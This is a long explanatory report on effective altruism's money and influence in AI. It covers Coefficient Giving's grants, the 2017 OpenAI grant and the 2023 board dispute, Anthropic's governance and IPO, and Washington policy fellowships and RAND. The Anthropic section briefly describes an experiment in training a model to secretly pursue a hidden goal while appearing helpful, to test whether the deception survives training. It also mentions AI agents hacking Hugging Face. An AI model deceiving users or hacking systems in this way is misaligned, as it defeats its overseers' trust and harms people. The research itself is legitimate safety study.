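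| AI's share of Coefficient's grants | about 26% | about 35% | probably a little under half |
| GiveWell's grants, from all donors | about 350 | 418 | about 1,000 |

The 2026 total for Coefficient is a minimum because it includes only the $1 billion for AI, $1 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations and $150 million already committed to biosecurity. It leaves out farm animals, housing and all other causes. The last row overlaps with the second, because much of GiveWell's money now comes from Coefficient.

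In two years Coefficient Giving's AI grants grew about sixfold and GiveWell's grants roughly tripled. AI received about half as much as GiveWell's programmes in 2024 and should receive about the same in 2026, but this money wasn't taken from malaria work. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. Its largest grant of any kind was $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which Coefficient paid $212 million and GiveWell the rest. Coefficient also funds health work that doesn't go through GiveWell, such as late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine.

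Smaller funders can favour one cause much more heavily. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, gave 86 per cent of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Animal welfare falls furthest short of the share members want. They would give it about 24 per cent of resources, but its expected share of 2022 funding, according to that year's tally, was around 5 per cent.

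### Why AI is paying for bednets

The extra health money has a lot to do with AI. Coefficient had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient expected far more philanthropic money in the coming years, much of it dependent on "some extremely volatile assets". If other donors are coming soon, it makes sense to spend now, because cheap ways of saving lives still lack funding and charities need time to grow.

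Coefficient also thought that if transformative AI went well, it might make the world so rich that far fewer people would need aid. A fixed sum for global health would then do more good this year than in ten years. The EA Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) said more bluntly that AI wealth and short timelines now determine the budget for bednets.

Both organisations had to lower their standards to spend so much. GiveWell used to look for programmes at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark and now accepts six. Coefficient will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, about twice its previous limit. Dalva thought the GiveWell gift was a mistake because, on many views about AI, pandemics or American democracy, a donation to those causes would achieve much more over ten years. That objection is hard to answer using the movement's own method.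 Coefficient would reply that it aims for the last dollar it spends on each cause to do the same amount of good.

Coefficient calls the gift a "one-off surge", so 2026 isn't a reliable guide to later years. If the GiveWell money falls back and the AI money doesn't, well over half of Coefficient's grants will go to AI.

### From earning to give to working on AI

By about 2015 the movement's central organisations were playing down earning to give. According to the EA Forum's history, billionaires such as Moskovitz, and later Bankman-Fried, brought in so much money that another banker's donations mattered less, while people who could do the work were scarce. The turn to AI probably added to this, because while a malaria charity can always buy more nets, AI safety was then a small field that needed researchers more than money.

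80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its list of world problems since 2016, and in 2025 it made advanced AI its main focus. It recommends government jobs as one way to influence how the technology develops. In the 2019 survey, people who had received its coaching were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future than similar people who hadn't. It's hard to say how much of that difference the coaching caused, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to seek coaching from 80,000 Hours.

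The growth is clearer in training programmes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which prepares people for careers in AI safety. The programme began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his annual letter that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

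Effective altruists' jobs have shifted towards AI more than their opinions have. About 630 respondents to the 2024 survey worked for an EA organisation or directly on one of the movement's causes. Of these, 42 per cent worked at least partly on AI risk and 19 per cent on global health, though they could name more than one cause. Part of the gap arises because most of GiveWell's money pays for nets, drugs and local health workers, few of whom would answer an EA survey, while grants for AI safety mainly pay the salaries of researchers and organisers.

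AI has also brought back earning to give in a new form. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill estimated that a technical safety researcher at some companies could start on about $1 million a year, including shares. Berger wrote that some people Coefficient wants to hire think a safety job at a big AI company, where they could earn millions, would do about as much good as making grants. People in these jobs can earn money to give away while working on the problem, whereas the banker of 2011 had to choose between the two. Effective altruists disagree about whether such jobs make AI safer or mainly help the companies build it faster.

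### A community with its own habits

With its own jobs, training and funders, AI safety began to look like a separate field. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into one such community, and they examined four mechanisms that hold it together:

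- online community-building, through web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities and what it will do;
- research papers on AI safety, which members also share and discuss on the forums;
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community cares about.

They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student then takes a paid job building language models and keeps up with safety research on the forums. Each step brings new ideas and new colleagues who already accept them, which is the "echo chamber" Karnofsky worried about in 2016.

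The study describes well how the community works but can't show that it is unusually closed. Physicists also have career advisers, papers and prizes. The student it describes is invented. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so readers can't tell whether those groups are more open to outside criticism. Their analysis also dates from soon after FTX's collapse, when far fewer people worked on AI safety than do now.

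### A legacy movement?

In 2019 Singer warned that effective altruism (EA) would struggle to stay broad if existential risk became its public face. By 2025 AI safety was doing so well by itself that some people instead wondered what EA was still for. MacAskill reported that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses, and that some people in AI safety regarded EA as a "legacy movement" that could be left to fade. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animals and giving.

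MacAskill proposed a third course. Effective altruists should help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. They should keep their existing causes but add problems that AI safety researchers mostly leave alone:

- whether AI systems can be harmed and should have rights;
- whether a small group could use AI to seize power;
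- how AI persuasion might damage public debate;
- who should govern space.

He suggested that about 15 per cent of members should work on causes outside the usual list for now, rising to 30 per cent or more, and that perhaps half of the movement's online debate should be about AGI.

His main argument is the old one about neglectedness. Companies pay technical safety researchers very well and fellowships train hundreds more, while hardly anyone works on AI-assisted coups. He admits that such neglected fields can't yet absorb many people, because they have few organisations to join, and compares them to AI risk in about 2014. The comparison is encouraging because work on AI risk has grown so much since then, but it is selective. Many other subjects that looked neglected in 2014 are still small because nobody found much to do about them.

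MacAskill also concedes that much of his case looks weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then matter more than everything else on his list. His plan would take the movement further from the priorities of its less engaged members, who want nearly half of its resources to go to people alive today. MacAskill would rather improve the movement's culture than enlarge it, partly because recruitment takes years to produce results and AGI might arrive before then. But he wants the movement to be able to cope if AGI doesn't come within ten years.

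He denied having left effective altruism for AI, and saw himself as applying the same principles to a world that had changed. That is consistent with his 2019 definition, which names no causes. But it also means that a newcomer can now infer very little from the movement's name about what its members will be doing in five years.

### A new name and new donors

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In his annual letter, Berger attributed the change to the organisation's "growing multidonor orientation". It had long spent mostly Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but in 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than twice as much as in 2024 and up to a fifth of its total giving.

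Distance from effective altruism may have been a further attraction. Berger told Ben Smith of the news site Semafor that the EA label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger still agreed with the movement's goal, and Coefficient still funds much of its infrastructure. MacAskill would probably think this shows too much concern for public relations. He thought that since FTX collapsed, leading effective altruists had worried so much about the brand that their online debate had withered, and that this had not improved the movement's reputation.

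The next donors are likely to come from AI companies. MacAskill expected hundreds of people to have "very substantial amounts to donate" because of the rising value of AI shares. Smith cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger estimated that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation does. They could give most of it to causes other than those effective altruists favour. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, makes its own grants and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

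Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Its independence from AI companies matters because it pays for outside checks on them. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient helped to start Redwood and still funds it. If Coefficient comes to rely on donors whose wealth is in AI shares, those donors will gain when the companies being checked do well. They may be sincere about safety, and many took their jobs because of it, but Coefficient would find it harder to support anything that might sharply reduce the companies' value, such as a long pause in development.

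The money may also never arrive. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient judged that future funding for global health was as likely to be "low or zero" as to be much larger than it expected. A crash in AI shares would reduce funding for malaria charities and AI safety groups at the same time, just after Coefficient had encouraged both to expand.

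## The OpenAI grant, Anthropic and the OpenAI board dispute

Effective altruists had ties to AI companies long before any of those companies were publicly traded. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a fifteen-month-old non-profit laboratory that worked mostly on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the partnership that came with the grant to matter more than the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

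### Buying influence

Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the few leading AI companies would influence the outcome far more than any group that only studied the risks. It looked for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build such AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, clearly qualified.

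A funder inside one of them could press for more safety research there and help make the subject respectable elsewhere. It would also learn about the field from the people leading it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for work on *alignment*, getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

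When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be safer. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some in future.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure didn't remove the conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify the leading laboratories, and two of them worked at the one it chose. It also consulted other laboratories and safety groups.

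Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, put the grant at more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was still only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI must have wanted something besides money, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Open Philanthropy saw its small share as an advantage, because it disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget. But a funder has little leverage over a company that can easily do without its money.

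Outsiders can't tell how much Karnofsky's board seat changed OpenAI. Open Philanthropy planned to ask, after three years, whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was a force for safety. It doesn't seem to have published its answers. While Karnofsky was on the board, until 2021, OpenAI adopted a charter committing it to develop powerful AI safely, but it also set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Even the charter is uncertain evidence of his influence, since Amodei, who already worked there, wrote most of it, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

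### Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei had been its vice-president for research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president for safety and policy. They said they left because they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning. OpenAI declined to comment on this for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million. It was led by Jaan Tallinn, who had debated AI risk with Karnofsky ten years earlier. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists other investors including Dustin Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder close to the movement.

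Anthropic's second funding round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, joined by two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Fortune (2025) puts FTX's investment at $500 million. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold most of the stake for $884 million to help repay customers.

Anthropic's founders feared advanced AI but built it because, they said, much safety research is impossible without advanced models to study. A Vox reporter watched one of the company's researchers, Evan Hubinger, plan such an experiment. He would train a version of the company's model, Claude, to secretly pursue the goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as it could while appearing to help the user. He would then apply the standard method of making models behave well, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, and see whether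 the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned him that the deception might disappear because lying is inefficient. A weak model can't deceive people very well, so running the experiment on one would teach the researchers little, whatever the result.

That is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to powerful models, but a weaker one for starting another company to build them, unless the existing companies would have refused the researchers access or ignored their findings.

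### The trust and Moskovitz's shares

A company that needs billions of dollars from investors will come under pressure to put profit first. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to resist that pressure. The trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

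The first five trustees all had ties to effective altruism. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who still chairs the trust, had been a managing director at GiveWell. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that has received about $200 million from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Zach Robinson, a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, went on to lead the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two were Jason Matheny, whose work on comparing charities had impressed Toby Ord, and Christiano.

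The trust's power has limits. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, another special share gave the founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, though they own far less of the company. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values their promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares at $112 billion, which implies a combined stake of about $140 billion, or 9 per cent of a $1.5 trillion company.

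The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk, read the company's filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trustees looked better suited to good corporate governance in general than to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider good, but experts told Boston 25 News that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

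Moskovitz's investment created a different problem, because his foundation was paying for research and policy work that could affect the value of his shares. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit whose name they haven't disclosed. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they wanted to avoid profiting personally. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the stake at $500 million and reported that the non-profit would reinvest the returns.

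The transfer addresses the suspicion that Moskovitz funds AI safety to make himself richer. But his giving still isn't independent of Anthropic, because the non-profit will have more to spend if the shares rise in value.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had unusual power to do this because the original non-profit still controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to make money for shareholders. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board.

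Three directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six hadn't agreed on replacements, so four votes were enough. Two of the four came from directors with ties to effective altruism:

- Helen Toner, who worked at a Washington think tank, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. She joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism.
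- Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and had become increasingly worried about the safety of advanced AI, but he wasn't known as an effective altruist.
- Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, wasn't known as one either.

The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples, so many staff and investors guessed that the directors had panicked about AI. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed effective altruism, which he called the board members' religion.

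Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many owned valuable shares and had been about to sell some. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. The board also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and taking charge of both, but he declined. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

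Toner explained the board's decision more fully on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and hadn't told it that he owned the company's start-up fund. She accused him of lying to other directors to get her removed after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

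In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked all of it with the people involved.

OpenAI's new board disputed that safety concerns led to Altman's dismissal. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which found in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct didn't require it. OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who received it had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman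 back.

The effective altruists on the board didn't have enough votes to dismiss the chief executive by themselves, and Sutskever's memo was about honesty. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for two days, said that the board hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety. But honesty and safety are hard to separate here. OpenAI had given its board control so that it could restrain the company if its technology became dangerous, and directors can't do that if the chief executive misleads them about safety checks. A director who took the danger very seriously would be quicker to see being misled as grounds for dismissal.

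Ideas about AI risk may have mattered more after the firing. When OpenAI's executives warned Toner that the company could collapse, she reportedly replied that this might be consistent with its mission. Few directors of an ordinary company would have said this, but OpenAI's charter supports her view because it puts humanity's interests ahead of the company's.

The dispute also severely tested the theory behind the 2017 grant. Sympathetic directors used the strongest power a board has, but they lost because the staff and Microsoft could rebuild the company without them. In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from the dispute that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure for profit and that governments must step in.

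Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend telling worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. Anthropic's structure is different, because outside trustees choose most of the directors and the founders now have a majority of the other votes. But if the trustees' directors fell out with the founders, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, just as OpenAI's did.

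### Did effective altruists speed up the race?

Some critics, including many within the movement, think people who feared AI helped bring it about sooner. The 2017 grant is the best-known evidence for this view and probably the weakest. OpenAI already existed and had far larger backers, and Microsoft's money later paid for its biggest models. Hoffman's point about endorsement may matter more, because the grant signaled to safety-minded researchers that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. Nobody has measured how many went there because of it.

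The ideas seem to have had more effect than the grant. Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the threat he saw in AI, according to the news agency AFP. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate progress towards human-level AI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but people who read that a technology could decide humanity's future sometimes conclude that they should build it themselves. Much of this influence came from the rationalists, before effective altruists began funding AI work on a large scale.

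Safety research also had commercial uses. When Anthropic introduced itself in 2021, it listed its team's earlier work, including research on learning from human preferences and GPT-3, the model that made OpenAI famous. Amodei and Christiano had worked on the preference research at OpenAI as a way to make AI follow people's wishes. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions rather than merely continue a text, which made its models better behaved and much easier to sell.

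Defenders reply that the AI race would have happened anyway. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and several of the world's richest companies had strong reasons to exploit it. If powerful AI was coming regardless, they argue, it was better to have cautious people among its builders.

This argument is persuasive about the technology as a whole but less so about Anthropic. The company relied heavily on the movement's donors in 2021 and 2022. Other investors might have funded it then, since the team was exceptional, but they would probably have asked for more control. By 2024 Anthropic could raise $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and no longer needed the movement's donors. The movement's money and people seem to have made Anthropic possible in its present form, and it is now one of the leading AI companies.

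It is harder to judge whether that has made AI safer. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, partly to avoid setting off a race. In 2023 it published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. In 2026 Anthropic was also willing to clash with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

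Anthropic's stock market filing gives critics better material. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The company also says it won't slow down alone. Leading companies in a race would be expected to behave this way, whatever their founders believe. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

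Critics say that people who own AI shares, or expect donations from those who do, will favour rules that protect Anthropic from competitors. The commercial interest is real. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic has given money to political groups that support AI regulation. But Karnofsky was planning to fund AI policy work in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't explain where these views came from. They could still influence which rules the movement pushes for, for example by leading it to prefer safety tests that Anthropic can pass over limits on the company's growth.

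### "I don't identify with that terminology"

Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. They also quote Daniela Amodei, who told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, who said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

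Many effective altruists found this evasive. Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela Amodei, had joined Anthropic that January. In 2010, when he was an unknown graduate student, Dario Amodei became the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, investors and executives have also signed it, including the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*.

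Signing a pledge to give to charity doesn't commit anyone to a movement's views on AI. Anthropic also had about 5,300 employees when it listed, so most of them have probably never had anything to do with effective altruism. The company has good reasons to avoid the label, which Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged and the Trump administration's allies now use as an insult. The journalist Alex Shultz suspects that some of its newly rich staff are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight", and makes the case against them in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026).

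Daniela Amodei has since compared herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party. This fuller answer fits the evidence better than her remark to *Wired*. The founders' largest commitment is to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Their promises are voluntary, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders can withdraw them.

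## Fellowships and think tanks in Washington, 2019 to 2024

In 2016 Karnofsky thought it was too early to regulate AI, but he wanted to fund policy analysis and fellowships. Open Philanthropy began doing this on a large scale in Washington in 2019, and by October 2023 staff at a think tank it supported were helping the White House with an executive order on AI.

The grants turned into influence in four steps:

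1. Fund a research centre whose leaders officials already trust.
2. Train people who understand the technology but have never worked in policy.
3. Place them in offices that are short of technical knowledge, and pay them while they are there.
4. Have detailed proposals ready when politicians decide to act.

### A research centre at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would focus first on AI. Its director was Jason Matheny, who had compared charities early on and had since run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the choice: people in defence and intelligence considered Matheny credible, and he shared the funder's interest in doing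 as much good as possible for the money.

Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved. The right action would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so good advice could be very valuable. It also thought security officials were too inclined to equate technological superiority with safety, since being ahead of China doesn't prevent accidents and a race to get ahead might cause them. Open Philanthropy admitted that a new centre drawing attention to AI might bring on the premature regulation it feared.

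One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its people for "key roles within the policy community", and some soon took such roles. In March 2021 Matheny went to work in the Biden White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding fellows, to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left, but five months after he did, it gave CSET its second-largest grant.

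Press reports usually give CSET's total as $97 million, which is the first $55 million plus $42 million in 2021. The $42 million figure appeared in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, gives $38.92 million instead. Good Ventures also lists an $8 million grant from January 2021, which the $97 million leaves out. The three recorded grants add up to $101.92 million, which fits The Hoya's statement that CSET had raised over $100 million in all. It is unclear where the newspaper's extra $3 million for 2021 came from.

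### Fellows for offices without engineers

Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET, kept meeting engineers who knew AI well but were risky to hire because they knew nothing about policy. It was easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he describes the fellowship he started for these engineers, first as an Open Philanthropy project and then as a separate charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

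Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible host offices, and fellows and offices choose each other. Horizon pays for each fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot didn't want to pay much more, because he was looking for people who would later stay on at a government salary. Many do, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support Horizon, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

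A Senate office without AI expertise is unlikely to turn down a free expert. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon found that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and that each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity (Bordelon, 2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and two congressional committees with a large part in writing AI rules.

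Some fellows worked on issues other than catastrophic risk. One helped run the health department's free Covid test programme, and others studied how to audit AI tools for fairness. The fellow with Senator Todd Young worked mainly on biotechnology.

Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, which newspapers give as "nearly $3 million." The grants went to individual fellows and some of their hosts, though some accounts call them seed money for Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Good Ventures' 2023 donation to Horizon at $11.8 million, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent charity.

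Zwetsloot said Horizon needed a wide range of donors to last. It is hard to check how far it has succeeded in finding them, because some of its money comes through donor-advised funds, which pass on other people's money and needn't reveal whose it is. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects figures from tax filings, lists about $10.9 million from two such funds in 2024.

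Many placements depend on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act lets universities, non-profits and some other bodies lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time. The lender remains the employer and either pays the salary itself or has the government reimburse it. Bordelon wrote that the Act covers fellows in Congress too. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders can't easily find out who is on loan or who pays them.

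### RAND's money and RAND's proposals

Matheny left the White House in 2022 and became head of the RAND Corporation, which has done research for the US government for 75 years. Open Philanthropy began giving to RAND too, and let Matheny decide how to spend the money.

| Gift to RAND | Amount | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | technology policy training, research fund |
| 2023 | $14 million | biosecurity |
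| October 2023 | $10.5 million | training, research fund, graduate school, China centre |
| July 2024 | $2.5 million | training, research fund |
| Later gift, undated | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | as in October 2023 |

These gifts add up to $41 million. Open Philanthropy also lists a $5 million gift with the same description as the last one. This may be a second gift or a different figure for the same one.

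Politico and Senator Ted Cruz, who later investigated RAND, each counted only part of Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND. Bordelon's figure in Politico, "more than $15 million", included the April gift and $10 million for biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy records as $14 million. Cruz's $16 million included the April gift and the October gift, described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, but left out the biosecurity gift. The grant records show a total of $30 million for 2023, almost twice either figure.

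Luke Muehlhauser, who headed Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants and had once led the Singularity Institute, recommended the April gift. On 17 April, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) suggested requiring licences to develop the most capable "frontier" models and to assemble the huge clusters of chips that train them. He also suggested outside safety tests, strict security and a way to shut down a training run in an emergency. He thought the US generally regulated too much, but that AI justified an exception because half the AI experts who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He presented the ideas as his own rather than Open Philanthropy's and warned that none had received enough scrutiny.

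Two days later Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Alstott called it "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the document wasn't finished.

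Two similar lists appeared in one week, which suggests possible coordination but doesn't show that the funder told RAND what to propose. The circle was small, and Muehlhauser had written that none of his ideas were original and that experts were already drafting details for most of them.

Alstott put a public version to a Senate subcommittee that September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He compared the checks he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, though he didn't use the word "licence", and said that developers could be made to hold back unsafe models. He also told the senators that existing AI could help someone plan a biological attack. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

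### What went into Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules, in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), cover largely the same topics as the two earlier lists but require less.

| | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters | Licence | Report any with over 10,000 advanced chips; secure them; check who uses them | Report any that can do 10²⁰ operations a second |
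| Frontier models | Licence to develop | Security rules, perhaps above 10²⁶ training operations | Report training plans and security measures above 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety tests | Some by an independent auditor | Independent assessment before, during and after training | Companies report their test results |
| Power to stop a model | Refuse a licence; emergency off switch | Hold back release | None |

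The closest match is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which Alstott had suggested six weeks earlier. He said this was several times more than any existing system had used, so the rule would at first cover only future models. The order added a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The order's rule for clusters was looser than Alstott's. Its threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, and a cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Alstott's 10,000 chips would reach only about a tenth of the order's threshold.

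The order did not include licensing. It used the Defense Production Act, an existing law on national defence, to make companies tell officials what they were building, but it did not let officials forbid it.

RAND helped with the order, but accounts differ on how much. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Politico reported in December that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. Cruz repeated that account in a 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. RAND's spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny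 had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true if his staff did the drafting.

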